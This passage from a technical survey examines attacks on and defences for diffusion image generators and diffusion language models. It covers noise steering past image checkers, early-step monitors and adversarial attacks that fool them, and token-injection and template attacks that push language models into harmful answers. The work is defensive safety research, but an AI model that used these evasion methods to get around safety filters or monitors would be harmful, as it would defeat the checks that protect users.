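This is weak evidence that steering defeats the checker. No independent judge counted how many of the images were unsafe, and harmless images would also pass. You et al. give no pass rate for the same targets with ordinary noise, and the attacker could choose noise that the checker was known not to flag. Their measure of how far the images departed from the prompts also looks wrong, because they call it a cosine distance, which cannot exceed 2, but report averages of 2.2 and 2.6.

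They argue that content moderation cannot detect the attack because it takes place outside the neural network. This does not follow for a final-image checker, which examines the image however it was produced. Their defence is more persuasive. When they supplied noise from a separate hardware source, the images became as varied as those from an untampered generator. An operator can therefore block this attack by protecting the noise source, without relying on the checker.

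No study seems to have steered the early steps while both the prompt filter and the final-image checker were running, and then had people count the unsafe images that reached the user. Such a test would also need a comparison group with ordinary noise to separate a rise in unsafe images from a rise in the checker's miss rate.

### Hosted services and open weights

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, described earlier, gives results for a set of checks rather than a single classifier. If every blocked attempt at sexual content would have produced an unsafe image, its figures imply a miss rate of about 0.6%. The true rate is higher if some blocked attempts were harmless, but it could still be far below the 70% that Giakoumoglou and colleagues found for OpenAI's public Moderation API. The two tests used different images and judges, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from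 combining several checks.

User controls affect these checks in different ways. Seeds and reference images can change the result without changing the text that a prompt filter checks. In editing tools that add noise to an upload, an edit-strength setting determines how much. At low strength, the output stays close to the upload, which the service has already had a chance to screen. As strength increases, the upload becomes a weaker guide to the output, so the final-image check matters more. A moderation setting that changes the checker's threshold directly changes its miss rate, whereas steering may not change that rate at all.

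Early-step steering also requires a generator with denoising steps. Stable Diffusion and FLUX have them, as did OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen, two older systems that Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe. The first DALL·E was autoregressive, meaning it generated an image piece by piece as a sequence. In its Images 2.5 card, OpenAI does not disclose which approach the system uses. Leng and colleagues describe a wider shift towards multimodal language models, which they contrast with generators that rely on repeated denoising. If a service used a model with no noisy latent, early-step steering would have nothing to act on, but the service's prompt filter and final check could work as before.

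With open weights, the person running the model decides whether to use a prompt filter or a final-image checker. Researchers routinely turn these checks off to study the model itself, as Leng and colleagues and Giakoumoglou and colleagues did. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' tests, prompts that openly asked for violence produced it 89.2% of the time, and prompts that openly asked for sexual content produced it 47.6% of the time. A user of these models therefore has little need to steer the early steps unless the developer has erased the concept from the weights.

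## Catching unsafe images during the early steps

Because the early steps determine much of the image, a defender can detect what it will show long before it is finished. In the two-class example, a latent at a_t = 0.1 looks like static, but anyone who knows the direction m can predict the final image almost perfectly from a weighted sum of the latent's values. An attacker who steers the early steps must move the latent towards a chosen result, which also changes this sum.

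How early a monitor can catch an unsafe image depends partly on the sampler. If the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, even an ideal monitor would be right only 84% of the time at a_t = 0.01, because later noise can still change the outcome. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the result. But a real model has no single known direction m, so developers have to learn from examples which patterns lead to unsafe images.

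### Three signals a monitor can use

One signal is the predicted noise. IGD, the detector from *Seeing It Before It Happens*, feeds it to a small classifier. The prediction contains information about the image because removing the predicted noise leaves the network's estimate of the picture. Early in the run, however, most of the prediction is the random noise itself.

The clean estimate removes that noise and gives the monitor something closer to a picture. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee used CLIP to compare decoded clean estimates with the finished images from three Stable Diffusion models. The similarity rose steadily and had passed 0.90 in all three by about step 35 of 50. Although step 35 is late, a rough estimate may reveal nudity or a weapon well before then.

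A monitor can also use activations, the numbers the network computes internally. Subtracting the unprompted run's activations from the prompted run's removes much of what comes from the latent and leaves the effect of the prompt.

This subtraction can hide concepts planted through steered noise. Suppose someone plants a concept in the starting noise and leaves the prompt empty, as in the M-ErasureBench tests. If the model's unprompted run also uses an empty prompt, the two runs are identical and their difference is zero, whatever the latent contains. With a harmless prompt, the difference mostly reflects that prompt and may contain only a weak trace of the planted concept. The clean estimate would still reflect the concept, so it looks like the better signal for this kind of attack, even though it is blurry.

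### How CSTI decides

Li and colleagues published a detector based on the activation difference in October 2026. They call it Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI). At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, it takes the activations H from one block inside the network and computes

D = H(prompt) − H(no prompt)

Each block has many channels, and each channel has one value for every position in the image. CSTI reduces a channel to two numbers, the average of D over all positions and the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average of D². If D is 0.4 at half the positions and −0.4 at the rest, the average is 0 and would miss the response, but the RMS is 0.4. In tests, CSTI caught 85.9% of unsafe prompts using the average alone, 82.6% using the RMS alone, and 94.5% using both.

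In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the chosen block has 1,280 channels, so the three readings produce 7,680 numbers. Li and colleagues trained each detector on only 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 safe examples, too few to set that many weights reliably. CSTI therefore uses principal component analysis to compress the numbers to the 128 combinations that vary most across the examples. A linear classifier then computes the risk score

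s = w · v + b

where v holds the 128 compressed values and training sets the weights w and the constant b. More complex classifiers did no better on average. Each generator and each concept needs its own detector, but the training requires no attack prompts.

The threshold comes from another 200 safe prompts. CSTI computes

p_safe = (1 + number of these prompts that score s or higher) / 201

and blocks the request if p_safe is 0.075 or less. In other words, it blocks a request if at most 14 of the 200 safe prompts score as high. If future safe requests resemble those 200 prompts, the expected false-positive rate, the share of safe requests that CSTI wrongly blocks, is at most 7.5%.

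In the tests, the actual rate averaged 4.2%. Versions that used a single reading did worse, at 15.9% for step 5, 13.5% for step 10 and 10.4% for step 15. All three exceed the 7.5% limit, which suggests that the safe test prompts differed from the ones used to set the threshold. An operator would need to set the threshold using safe requests from its own users.

### How much CSTI catches

To compare CSTI with other detectors, Li and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it blocked at most 15 of 300 safe test prompts, a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts each detector caught, with nudity and violence weighted equally. Latent Guard, which checks text embeddings, had the highest average of the three prompt filters tested. Wukong uses features from inside the network, and DAG (Detect-and-Guide) uses cross-attention maps. The last column gives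 the time saved when CSTI stops a request.

| Generator | Latent Guard | IGD | Wukong | DAG | CSTI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 40.3% | 90.8% | 84.2% | 49.3% | 94.9% | 70.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40.3% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 54.0% | 94.8% | 70.2% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 42.0% | 83.8% | 80.0% | 42.7% | 94.8% | 71.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 42.8% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 60.0% | 92.4% | 61.4% |
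| Z-Image | 41.2% | 79.8% | 76.2% | 55.4% | 95.8% | 62.2% |

Some prompt filters with low average scores are weak mainly on violent prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, GuardT2I caught 84.6% of the nudity prompts from Ring-A-Bell but only 24.9% of the violent ones. CSTI's lowest score was 78.4%, on the MMA-Diffusion prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Li and colleagues chose the 5% thresholds using the safe test prompts. This treats all the detectors alike, so the ranking is fair, but an operator would not have the test prompts when setting a threshold.

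The reading at step 5 alone caught 88.4% of the nudity prompts and 85.2% of the violent ones at the same false-positive rate. Most of the signal is therefore available a tenth of the way through the run, though CSTI may be detecting the meaning of the prompt rather than the emerging picture. Li and colleagues count a request as unsafe whether or not it would have produced an unsafe image, so their results cannot show which of these CSTI detects.

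### What the CSTI tests leave out

The attacks in these tests were crafted prompts, present from step 1, and none put a signal into the latent. CSTI also makes its only decision after step 15, which is too early to catch Han and Lee's mid-run attacks, in which the prompt was still harmless at all three readings.

The single decision is less of a problem for a hosted service, because users normally cannot change anything after sampling starts. Their prompt, seed and uploaded picture have already had some effect by step 5. The lack of tests with a harmless prompt and a steered starting latent is a bigger gap, since a user might be able to influence that latent through an upload.

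### Repeated monitoring and correction

Han and Lee's controller corrects the image instead of stopping generation. It acts nine times in a 50-step run, from step 5 to step 45. Each time, a small network called a probe gives the clean estimate a risk score from 0 to 1. Han and Lee trained the probe to reproduce the combined scores of NudeNet and OpenAI's Moderation API on the decoded estimate, so the controller does not need to run the decoder or call the API.

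The controller combines this score with summary statistics of the latent and the predicted noise. It also keeps a memory of earlier checks, which helps it respond to a sudden rise in risk. It outputs a correction strength, a, between 0 and 1.

The correction uses the same three predictions as Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). Let Δc be the prompt's effect, ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt), and let Δu be the effect of a text describing unsafe content, ε(unsafe) − ε(no prompt). Where the two have the same sign and Δu is at least 0.05 in size, the controller computes

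d = sign(Δu) · min(|Δc|, |Δu|)

Everywhere else, d is 0. The sampler then uses

ε̃ = ε(guided) − 3 · a · d

In the running example, Δc is 0.10 and Δu is 0.15, so d is 0.10. A full-strength correction changes the guided prediction from 0.95 to 0.65, while SLD changed it to −0.175. The correction has the same effect here as lowering the guidance scale from 7.5 to 4.5. Since d is never larger than the prompt's effect, the controller can weaken the prompt's influence but cannot reverse it.

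The formula also limits what the controller can do about steered noise. If the prompt is empty, Δc is 0 and so is d. The probe might detect a concept planted in the latent, but the controller could not remove it. An operator could instead stop generation whenever the risk score stayed high.

Han and Lee trained the controller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for lowering the risk score and for producing a safe, attractive image that matches the prompt. They penalized it for strong corrections and for moving the latent far from its original course. The reward for lowering the risk score grows towards the end of the run, when clean estimates are more reliable.

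More frequent checks leave fewer unsafe images but take longer. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, checking at every step left 17% of images unsafe and took 4.35 seconds per image, while checking every five steps left 21% unsafe and took 2.05 seconds. With six steps between checks, the unsafe rate jumped to 34%. Han and Lee think this happened because unsafe content had more time to spread before the next correction. The jump is surprisingly large, since going from five steps to six only reduces the number of checks from nine to eight.

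With ordinary prompts, the controller and SAFREE each left 21% of images unsafe. The controller's main advantage was against the mid-run attacks described earlier.

#### Attacks on the probe

Han and Lee also tested attackers who knew how the probe worked and could calculate how to fool it. AUROC in the table is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen unsafe example a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect probe would have an AUROC of 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

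| Attack | AUROC | Unsafe examples missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 4% |
| Makes the final image less safe | 0.91 | 9% |
| Also lowers the probe's score | 0.87 | 13% |
| Targets the probe and controller together | 0.83 | 17% |

The probe remained useful, but the strongest attack quadrupled its miss rate. These figures may be too favourable, because they measure agreement with the two classifiers used to train the probe. An attack that fooled those classifiers and the probe in the same way would not count as a miss. Han and Lee limited the attacks to small changes and used only one family of optimisation methods, so a larger or different attack might succeed more often.

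### Restricting attention to unsafe patches

Yang and colleagues' Unified Visual Safety Regulator takes a more local approach, looking for unsafe parts of the picture within the first few steps. It works on FLUX.1 [dev] and the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext.

To prepare the regulator, developers generate a few unsafe images, mark the unsafe regions and save the attention outputs from those regions as reference patches. During generation, the regulator compares each patch of the forming image with the saved ones, flags close matches and keeps the main connected regions. Two images gave 29 reference patches, and adding six more images lowered the share of unsafe results only from 9.3% to 8.9%.

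When the model generates from text, the regulator replaces 99.9% of the attention output in the flagged patches with random noise during the early steps. Later steps refill those patches, much as they do with IRECE, which replaces part of the latent.

During image editing, the regulator mainly weakens the connections from flagged patches to the prompt and the reference image. It cuts the attention scores to 20% of their original value in the core of the unsafe region and to 40% around the edge. The network exponentiates these scores to get attention weights, so the effect on a strong connection is large. Cutting a score from 3 to 0.6 reduces its weight from about 20 to 1.8 before normalisation. The regulator also slightly strengthens attention to the safe parts of the image.

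For text-to-image generation, Yang and colleagues report an erasure rate of 91%, the share of 1,039 hostile prompts that did not produce an image flagged for nudity. The unprotected model already scored 57% on this measure. Protection reduced the number of flagged images by 78%, from 449 to 97.

In a test with 207 unsafe reference images, 46 still led to flagged results with the regulator, compared with 175 without it. This matches the reported editing rate of 77%. In a harder test with 449 reference images, 151 led to flagged results, an erasure rate of only 66%.

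The regulator examines patches of the image rather than the prompt, so it might also detect a concept that came from the starting noise. But Yang and colleagues tested it only with prompts and reference images.

### Restarting or repairing the image

Other 2026 methods use what they find in a partial image to change the prompt's embeddings or repaint part of the picture. Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, embed the clean estimate with CLIP and compare it with a list of prohibited concepts. They check every step for up to ten steps. If the similarity to any concept exceeds 0.19, an optimiser makes a small change to the prompt's embeddings, and generation restarts from the same starting noise. This can repeat up to five times at the strongest setting in their main results.

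On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the strongest setting cut the nudity detection rate for the P4D prompts from 72.8% to 5.4%, while SAFREE cut it to 54.4%. Starting the correction at the first sign of a violation also balanced safety and image quality better than starting it at a fixed step.

The restart may not help against steered noise, because it keeps the starting noise and changes only the prompt's embeddings. A hosted service could instead draw fresh noise, which would remove any signal planted in the original noise. This would also change the picture's composition, but that seems acceptable after a violation.

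*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) intervenes much later. It decodes the image at selected steps and uses a classifier to check for nudity or violence. If the classifier finds any, an inpainting model, which redraws part of an image, generates five repairs. GuardPaint keeps the best one only if it improves safety without spoiling the image or its match to the prompt.

The classifier identified 78% of the nude images and 89% of the violent ones in its own test set, so many unsafe images would go unrepaired. If none of the five repairs is good enough, generation continues with the original, unsafe latent. A service using this system would still need to check the final image or stop generation when repair fails.

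### Whether to intervene early or late

Dhoot and colleagues decode the noisy latent itself and report that coherent structure typically appears only after 70 to 80% of the run. The clean estimate and the activations can reveal content that the noise still hides in a decoded latent, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with CSTI's success at step 5.

An early correction has more steps to take effect, which helps explain why Han and Lee's controller did worst against the mid-run attack that came at the latest step. Stopping early also saves more computing time. But early readings caused more false alarms in the CSTI tests, and an early correction can change the image's whole composition.

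Intervening beyond the early steps can greatly reduce unsafe output. When Yang and colleagues' regulator acted at every step of text-to-image generation, the share of prompts that produced flagged nudity fell from 9.3% to 0.8%. The rate for blood fell from 33.3% to 8.3%, but the rate for weapons fell only from 40% to 35.5%. Images matched their prompts almost as well as before, with a small drop for weapons. Yang and colleagues prefer early intervention partly to avoid visible flaws, which the prompt-matching measure might not capture. For editing, they recommend acting at every step because the reference image continues to influence the picture.

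*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features, and adjusts the features related to safety. It compares "middle" and "late" interventions, but in the main results "late" means near the output end of the network, which data passes through at every denoising step. Xue, Wang and colleagues say they did not trace the effect to particular timesteps, so the study does not show whether intervening at late steps works better than at early ones.

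Intervening in the network's late blocks was less effective than intervening in its middle blocks. Before any intervention, 24.7% of images from FLUX.1 [dev] were unsafe. In the version that Xue and colleagues adapted to a new type of unsafe content, intervention reduced this to 18.9% in the middle blocks but only to 24.4% in the late blocks. Their full method, which also chooses where to intervene, reduced it to 11.5%. Even then, 38% of prompts produced at least one unsafe image in ten attempts.

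For a hosted service, an early check makes sense because it can stop clear violations with little compute. Later checks can catch what it misses, and they are even more important for an editing service.

### False alarms and image quality

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when unsafe requests are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are unsafe. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 5% of safe requests would stop 95 unsafe requests and 495 safe ones, so 84% of the blocked requests would be safe. CSTI might save 70% of the time on each blocked request, but only about 4% across the whole service, mostly from blocking safe requests.

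Safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones are even harder to classify correctly. Li and colleagues tested CSTI on 1,600 such prompts after adapting it with 200 similar examples. It wrongly blocked 5.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DAG wrongly blocked 7.8% and 8.1%, respectively, while a simple text classifier blocked 38.4%.

A false alarm does less harm if the system corrects the image instead of refusing the request, because the user still gets a picture, perhaps with an altered patch. In text-to-image tests on ordinary captions, Yang and colleagues' method for finding unsafe patches had a false-positive rate of 6% for nudity and 18% for weapons. Generation took 19 seconds without the regulator, 21 seconds when it found nothing, and 25 seconds when it intervened.

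Corrections also affect overall image quality. Researchers often measure this with FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images; lower is better. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Han and Lee's controller raised FID from 14.4 to 15.8, compared with 17.1 for SAFREE and 18.8 for SLD's strongest setting. In Xue and colleagues' tests of the adapted version, FID was 1.4 when they intervened in the text encoder, 6.4 in the middle blocks and 11.9 in the late blocks. FID values are comparable only within a study, because each study uses different images.

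Trying to block many concepts at once can make both safety and quality worse. When Sakurai and colleagues added Picasso's style to a list that already covered nudity and two cartoon characters, FID rose from 12.8 to 27.2 and the nudity detection rate on the P4D prompts rose from 24% to 34%. They suggest that each added concept leaves the optimiser fewer acceptable ways to change the prompt.

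## What early injection does to diffusion language models

Some language models also start from a blank and fill it in over many steps. Researchers have tested early injection more directly in these models than in image generators, because they can put a chosen word into an unfinished answer and see what follows.

### How masked diffusion writes an answer

Most chatbots generate text from left to right, so each new token (a word or part of a word) depends only on the tokens before it. A diffusion language model starts with an answer in which every position is masked. At each denoising step, the network predicts a token for every masked position at once, using the prompt and any tokens already in place on either side. The sampler keeps some of these predictions and masks the rest again (re-masking). The kept tokens are committed, which means later steps can use them but normally cannot change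 them.

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, give the usual rule for a single position. Suppose a share u of the answer is in place and the schedule calls for a share u′ after the next step. The sampler then fills each masked position with probability

(u′ − u) / (1 − u)

Going from a quarter of the answer to half of it means filling each remaining gap with probability 0.25/0.75, or one in three.

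Here is a harmless eight-token answer to a question about which pet to get. The model writes it in four steps, committing two tokens at each. For simplicity, every word is one token.

| After step | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| 0 | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | □ cat □ □ □ □ flat □ |
| 2 | □ cat would □ □ □ flat well |
| 3 | A cat would suit □ □ flat well |
| 4 | A cat would suit a small flat well |

At step 1 the network also predicted words for the other six positions, but the sampler discarded them. If someone had put "dog" in the second position at that step, the model might have written "A dog would need a walk every day". The rest of the answer changes to fit one early word, and the sampler cannot change that word later.

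### One token at the first step

Yamabe and Sakuma (2025), in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, measured how much harm an injected token can do. They use "priming vulnerability" to mean a model's tendency to finish a harmful answer when tokens complying with the harmful request appear partway through denoising. They tested three open models, LLaDA Instruct, LLaDA 1.5 and MMaDA, on 100 harmful requests, generating 128-token answers in 128 steps. At a chosen step, they replaced the model's prediction with a harmful answer written by a model without safety training, re-masked it to the usual level for that step, and let the model finish. This intervention requires white-box access.

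An injection at step 1 leaves only one token of the harmful answer in place, but it raised the attack success rate on LLaDA Instruct from 2% to 21%, as judged by GPT-4o. The average over three runs was 17.3%. With an injection at step 16, the rate passed 80% on all three models. The MMaDA result means little, because that model already gave harmful answers to 79.7% of the requests without an injection.

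The masking rule chose the surviving token at random, so it was not necessarily a word of agreement. In a separate measurement, Yamabe and Sakuma added up the model's probabilities for several refusal phrases. Four tokens from a harmful answer brought the total close to zero, even though some of those tokens presumably carried little meaning on their own.

Later injections did more damage, but they also contained more text. An injection at step 16 leaves about 16 harmful tokens in place. One at step 32 leaves about 32, so the attacker has written about a quarter of the answer that the judge rates. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

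An attacker who changes only the prompt can exploit the same weakness, although Yamabe and Sakuma used the model's weights to find suitable prompts.

### Why ordinary safety training misses it

Yamabe and Sakuma trace the weakness to where safety training starts. Developers usually train the model to refuse when the whole answer is masked. In their notation, q is the harmful request, r is a harmful answer, r_0 is the fully masked answer and r_t is a partly filled one that contains some of r. They state informally that

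p(r | q, r_t) > p(r | q, r_0)

Ordinary training lowers the right-hand side, which does not guarantee that the left-hand side will fall.

Suppose a model commits an agreeing token at the first step in 5% of runs, 40% of those runs end in a harmful answer, and no other runs do. The overall rate of harmful answers is then 2%. Safety training could make the agreeing token ten times rarer without changing the 40%. The overall rate would fall to 0.2%, which would look like a great success, but someone who placed the token directly would still get a harmful answer 40% of the time. The training also gives the model little practice in recovering from the token, because its own runs now rarely contain it.

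### Recovery Alignment

As a remedy, Yamabe and Sakuma propose training on contaminated answers. Their method, Recovery Alignment, takes a harmful request and a harmful answer from an existing dataset, keeps some of the answer's tokens and masks the rest. The diffusion model completes the answer, and a separate reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the diffusion model's weights to raise the score.

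The number of harmful tokens grows steadily during training, so the model learns from easy cases first. When Yamabe and Sakuma used the hardest cases from the start, the model did not learn to recover well. With too much contamination, the model learned to produce meaningless text that the reward model scored highly.

The table gives attack success rates for LLaDA Instruct. The middle column shows the same reinforcement learning without the contaminated answers.

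| Step of injection | Original model | Trained from fully masked answers | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 17.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 22.0% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| 32 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |

Comparing the last two columns supports the diagnosis. Both models had the same kind of training and looked about equally safe without an attack, but only the one whose training included contaminated answers could recover from them. LLaDA 1.5 gave similar results. MMaDA improved less, from 98.3% to 34.3% at step 16, and was still at 79.3% at step 32.

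It's hard to say what a good result at step 32 would be, because a quarter of the answer is fixed harmful text, and Yamabe and Sakuma think a safe answer that fits that text is practically impossible. The evaluation methods also gave different results for these answers. GPT-4o rated 50.7% of them harmful, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 rated 28.3% harmful, and a search for refusal phrases counted 14.3% as successful attacks.

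Recovery Alignment also helped against attacks that it was not trained on. Prompts designed to exploit the priming vulnerability succeeded 58.0% of the time on the original LLaDA Instruct and 11.3% after Recovery Alignment. The success rate of a template attack, which supplies parts of the answer before denoising starts, fell from 92.0% to 35.7%. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that a harmful answer has to pass through partly harmful states however the attacker produced it, which gives the model more chances to detect the harm. The improvement was smaller when the prompt disguised the request well. The success rate of one such method fell only from 92.7% to 72.3%.

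Training took about 16 hours on four high-end graphics processors. LLaDA's average over 11 general benchmarks hardly changed (52.2% before, 52.6% after), but some scores fell. Its score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 22.0% to 17.1%, and its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 74.4% to 71.6%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop there is eight problems and could be chance. The PIQA score also fell on LLaDA 1.5, by 4.3 points, so that loss is probably real.

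In a related approach, *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to output a marker that ends the answer wherever harmful content begins. The training uses random masking so that the response does not depend on the order in which the sampler fills the masked positions.

### When and where refusals form

In left-to-right models, safety depends heavily on the first few words of the answer. A diffusion model can commit the last word first, so the step at which it commits a token need not match the token's position. In *Beyond Token Positions* (September 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues tracked steps and positions in LLaDA and Dream. They found that refusal words were most often the model's leading prediction within the first 8% of steps and the first 2 to 8% of positions.

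To test the two factors separately, the researchers placed a short phrase in the answer before denoising began and varied its position. They used a phrase of agreement in the safety-trained versions of the models and a refusal in the base versions, which had no safety training. The table gives the share of answers rated unsafe.

| Position of the phrase | LLaDA, agreement | Dream, agreement | Base LLaDA, refusal | Base Dream, refusal |
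|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| At the start | 93.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| An eighth of the way in | 71.9% | 31.6% | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| A quarter | 51.1% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| Three quarters | 29.7% | 5.1% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that early commitments matter wherever they fall in the answer, and call this shallow-step alignment. The LLaDA results support this, since an agreement placed three quarters of the way through the answer still raised the unsafe rate from 1.3% to 29.7%. In Dream, the effect nearly disappeared when the agreement was placed halfway through, so position seems to matter more in that model.

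They also committed a single refusal word at different steps. Doing so helped most in the first few steps and had little effect after about step 8 in the base models. However, they intervened only when a refusal word was already the model's top prediction at some position. Such predictions occur mostly in the early steps, so the tests at later steps probably intervened in fewer answers, which would make a late refusal look less useful than it is.

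#### Refusals that disappear before the model commits them

In LLaDA, a refusal token was the leading prediction at some point in 98% of the runs that ended unsafely, but the model committed one only 4.1% of the time. In safe runs, it committed one 98% of the time. The refusal signal lasted an average of 21.3 consecutive steps in safe runs and 7.4 in unsafe ones. Dream showed the same pattern.

The 98% figure may be too high. Wang and colleagues' list of refusal tokens for LLaDA includes "but", "information" and "provide", which can easily appear in a helpful answer. They removed tokens that were also common in harmless runs, but their harmless prompts were programming problems, where such words are presumably rare. The difference in how long the signal lasts is more convincing, because the same list applies to both groups.

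#### RAEC

Wang and colleagues used these findings to build Refusal-Aware Early Commitment (RAEC), which changes the sampler and leaves the weights alone. At each of the first eight steps, it examines the first eight positions that are still masked. It adds up the probability of all the refusal tokens at a position, m_ref, and of a short list of agreeing tokens, m_agree. It then checks that

m_ref ≥ τ and m_ref ≥ m_agree + 0.001

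and that at least one refusal token is among the ten likeliest candidates. If all this holds for three steps in a row, RAEC commits the likeliest refusal token, up to twice per answer.

For LLaDA, τ is very low, at 0.00589. A position passes if refusal tokens have a combined probability of 1% and agreeing tokens 0.4%, even if an unrelated word has a probability of 90%. RAEC relies on the signal persisting and on refusal tokens rarely reaching even this level in harmless runs.

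On the HarmBench collection of harmful requests, RAEC lowered the unsafe rate from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. Scores on mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a percentage point. On another set of requests, LLaDA's rate rose from 1.28% to 1.60%, which is one more unsafe answer out of 313.

RAEC's results against injection are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that, on 100 requests, a template attack on LLaDA succeeded 8% of the time without RAEC and 6% with it. Two human reviewers found somewhat larger drops, from 14% to 7% and from 12% to 8%. But when Yamabe and Sakuma ran nominally the same attack on the same model and benchmark, Llama Guard 3, which both studies used, rated 83% of the answers harmful. Wang and colleagues must have tested a much weaker version, so their results provide little evidence of how well RAEC would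 work against the stronger one.

### DiffuGuard

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) had already found in *DiffuGuard* that early tokens have a lasting effect, which they call denoising-path dependence. In 64-step runs, they forced a refusal word into the first position of the answer at steps ranging from 1 to 32. The earlier they did this, the more the attack success rate fell. They inserted the word whether or not the model had predicted it, so this is cleaner evidence about timing than Wang and colleagues' single-word test.

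They also found a problem with how LLaDA and similar models choose which tokens to keep. The sampler usually keeps the predictions with the highest confidence. When a disguised request makes both a refusal and an agreement likely, at different positions, the sampler keeps the stronger one and may never return to the weaker one. Choosing tokens at random lowered the success rate of one set of disguised prompts from 24.0% to 20.7%, but it also lowered LLaDA's score on a mathematics test from 74.7% to 63.9%.

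DiffuGuard, their defence, therefore uses randomness mainly at the start. It ranks each prediction by

(1 − α) · confidence + α · R

where R is a random number between 0 and 1. The weight α falls in a straight line from its initial value to zero at the last step. Suppose α starts at 0.3, and an agreeing word has a confidence of 0.8 while a refusal word elsewhere has 0.6. At step 1, the refusal word ranks higher about 14% of the time. By the middle of the run, α is about 0.15 and the refusal word can no longer win. With this schedule, the disguised prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the mathematics score recovered to 71.7%.

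The second part of DiffuGuard checks the text after the model has written it. It compares the network's average internal state for the whole input with its state for the bare harmful request inside it. A large difference suggests that the surrounding text has pushed the model away from its normal response. Models like LLaDA often write long answers in blocks, finishing one before starting the next. DiffuGuard then re-masks a random share of the first block, forbids the removed tokens from returning to the same positions, and has the model fill the gaps. This repair is possible because DiffuGuard breaks the rule that committed tokens stay fixed. The method requires the operator to separate the underlying request from the text around it, which may be difficult with a well-disguised prompt.

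Only the repair substantially reduced the success of template attacks on LLaDA. The attacks succeeded 98.7% of the time on the undefended model, 98.1% with only the random ranking, and 51.9% with the repair, whether or not the random ranking was on. It makes sense that the random ranking made little difference, because the attacker's tokens are in place from the start and never have to be selected.

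Li, Nie and colleagues report that DiffuGuard, combined with a safety reminder added to the prompt, cut average attack success from 47.9% to 14.7% across six kinds of attack and four models. DiffuGuard alone cut it to 27.8%, and the reminder alone cut it to about 33%.

Yusuf and colleagues' Safety-Aware Denoiser also acts from the first step, but it adjusts the predictions themselves. It uses a collection of unsafe texts to estimate what an unsafe answer would contain at each position, giving more weight to the texts that best match the answer so far. It then computes

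safe prediction = prediction + β · (prediction − unsafe prediction)

where β grows with the estimated risk. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.6, the unsafe texts suggest 0.9 and β is 0.5, the word's probability falls to 0.45. Yusuf and colleagues adapted the method from an image generator and stop the guidance partway through to protect quality. An early start is especially important with text, since adjusting a prediction does nothing to a token that the sampler has already committed.

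### Evidence that sampling suppresses unsafe answers

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that denoising in many steps can itself make a model safer. In their test, a standard attack that uses a model's weights to optimise the prompt succeeded 16% of the time on LLaDA 1.5, compared with a published figure of about 50% for Llama-3-8B, which writes from left to right. Fragments of agreement often appeared in the early steps, but the final answer was a refusal.

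To follow this through a run, they sampled possible answers at each step and counted the share with no refusal phrase in it. Averaged over 100 requests, this share fell as denoising went on. They then assumed that every step multiplies the probability of an unsafe answer by some factor below 1. If an attack raises that probability to δ with k steps left, the final probability is at most

δ · (f_1 · f_2 · … · f_k)

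where each f is the factor for one step. With a factor of 0.95 throughout, 20 remaining steps would reduce the risk to 36% of its value, and 100 steps would reduce it to less than 1%. On this view, an early attack is the easiest to correct, because more steps remain.

The formula follows from the assumption, but the evidence for the assumption is limited. The average can fall over the whole run even if some steps don't reduce the risk. A search for refusal phrases also can't distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one that doesn't refuse.

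The comparison with Llama-3-8B is also weak, because the two models had different training and He et al. made LLaDA 1.5 generate text from left to right to suit the attack. When Yamabe and Sakuma used prompts suited to diffusion models, their attack succeeded 49.5% of the time on LLaDA 1.5, about the same as the Llama figure. At least part of LLaDA 1.5's apparent safety may therefore come from using an attack designed for another kind of model.

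In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues address the first of these problems by separating the effect of the sampling method from the effect of what the model has learned. They conclude that the choice between left-to-right and diffusion sampling plays a central role in safety.

### How both findings can hold

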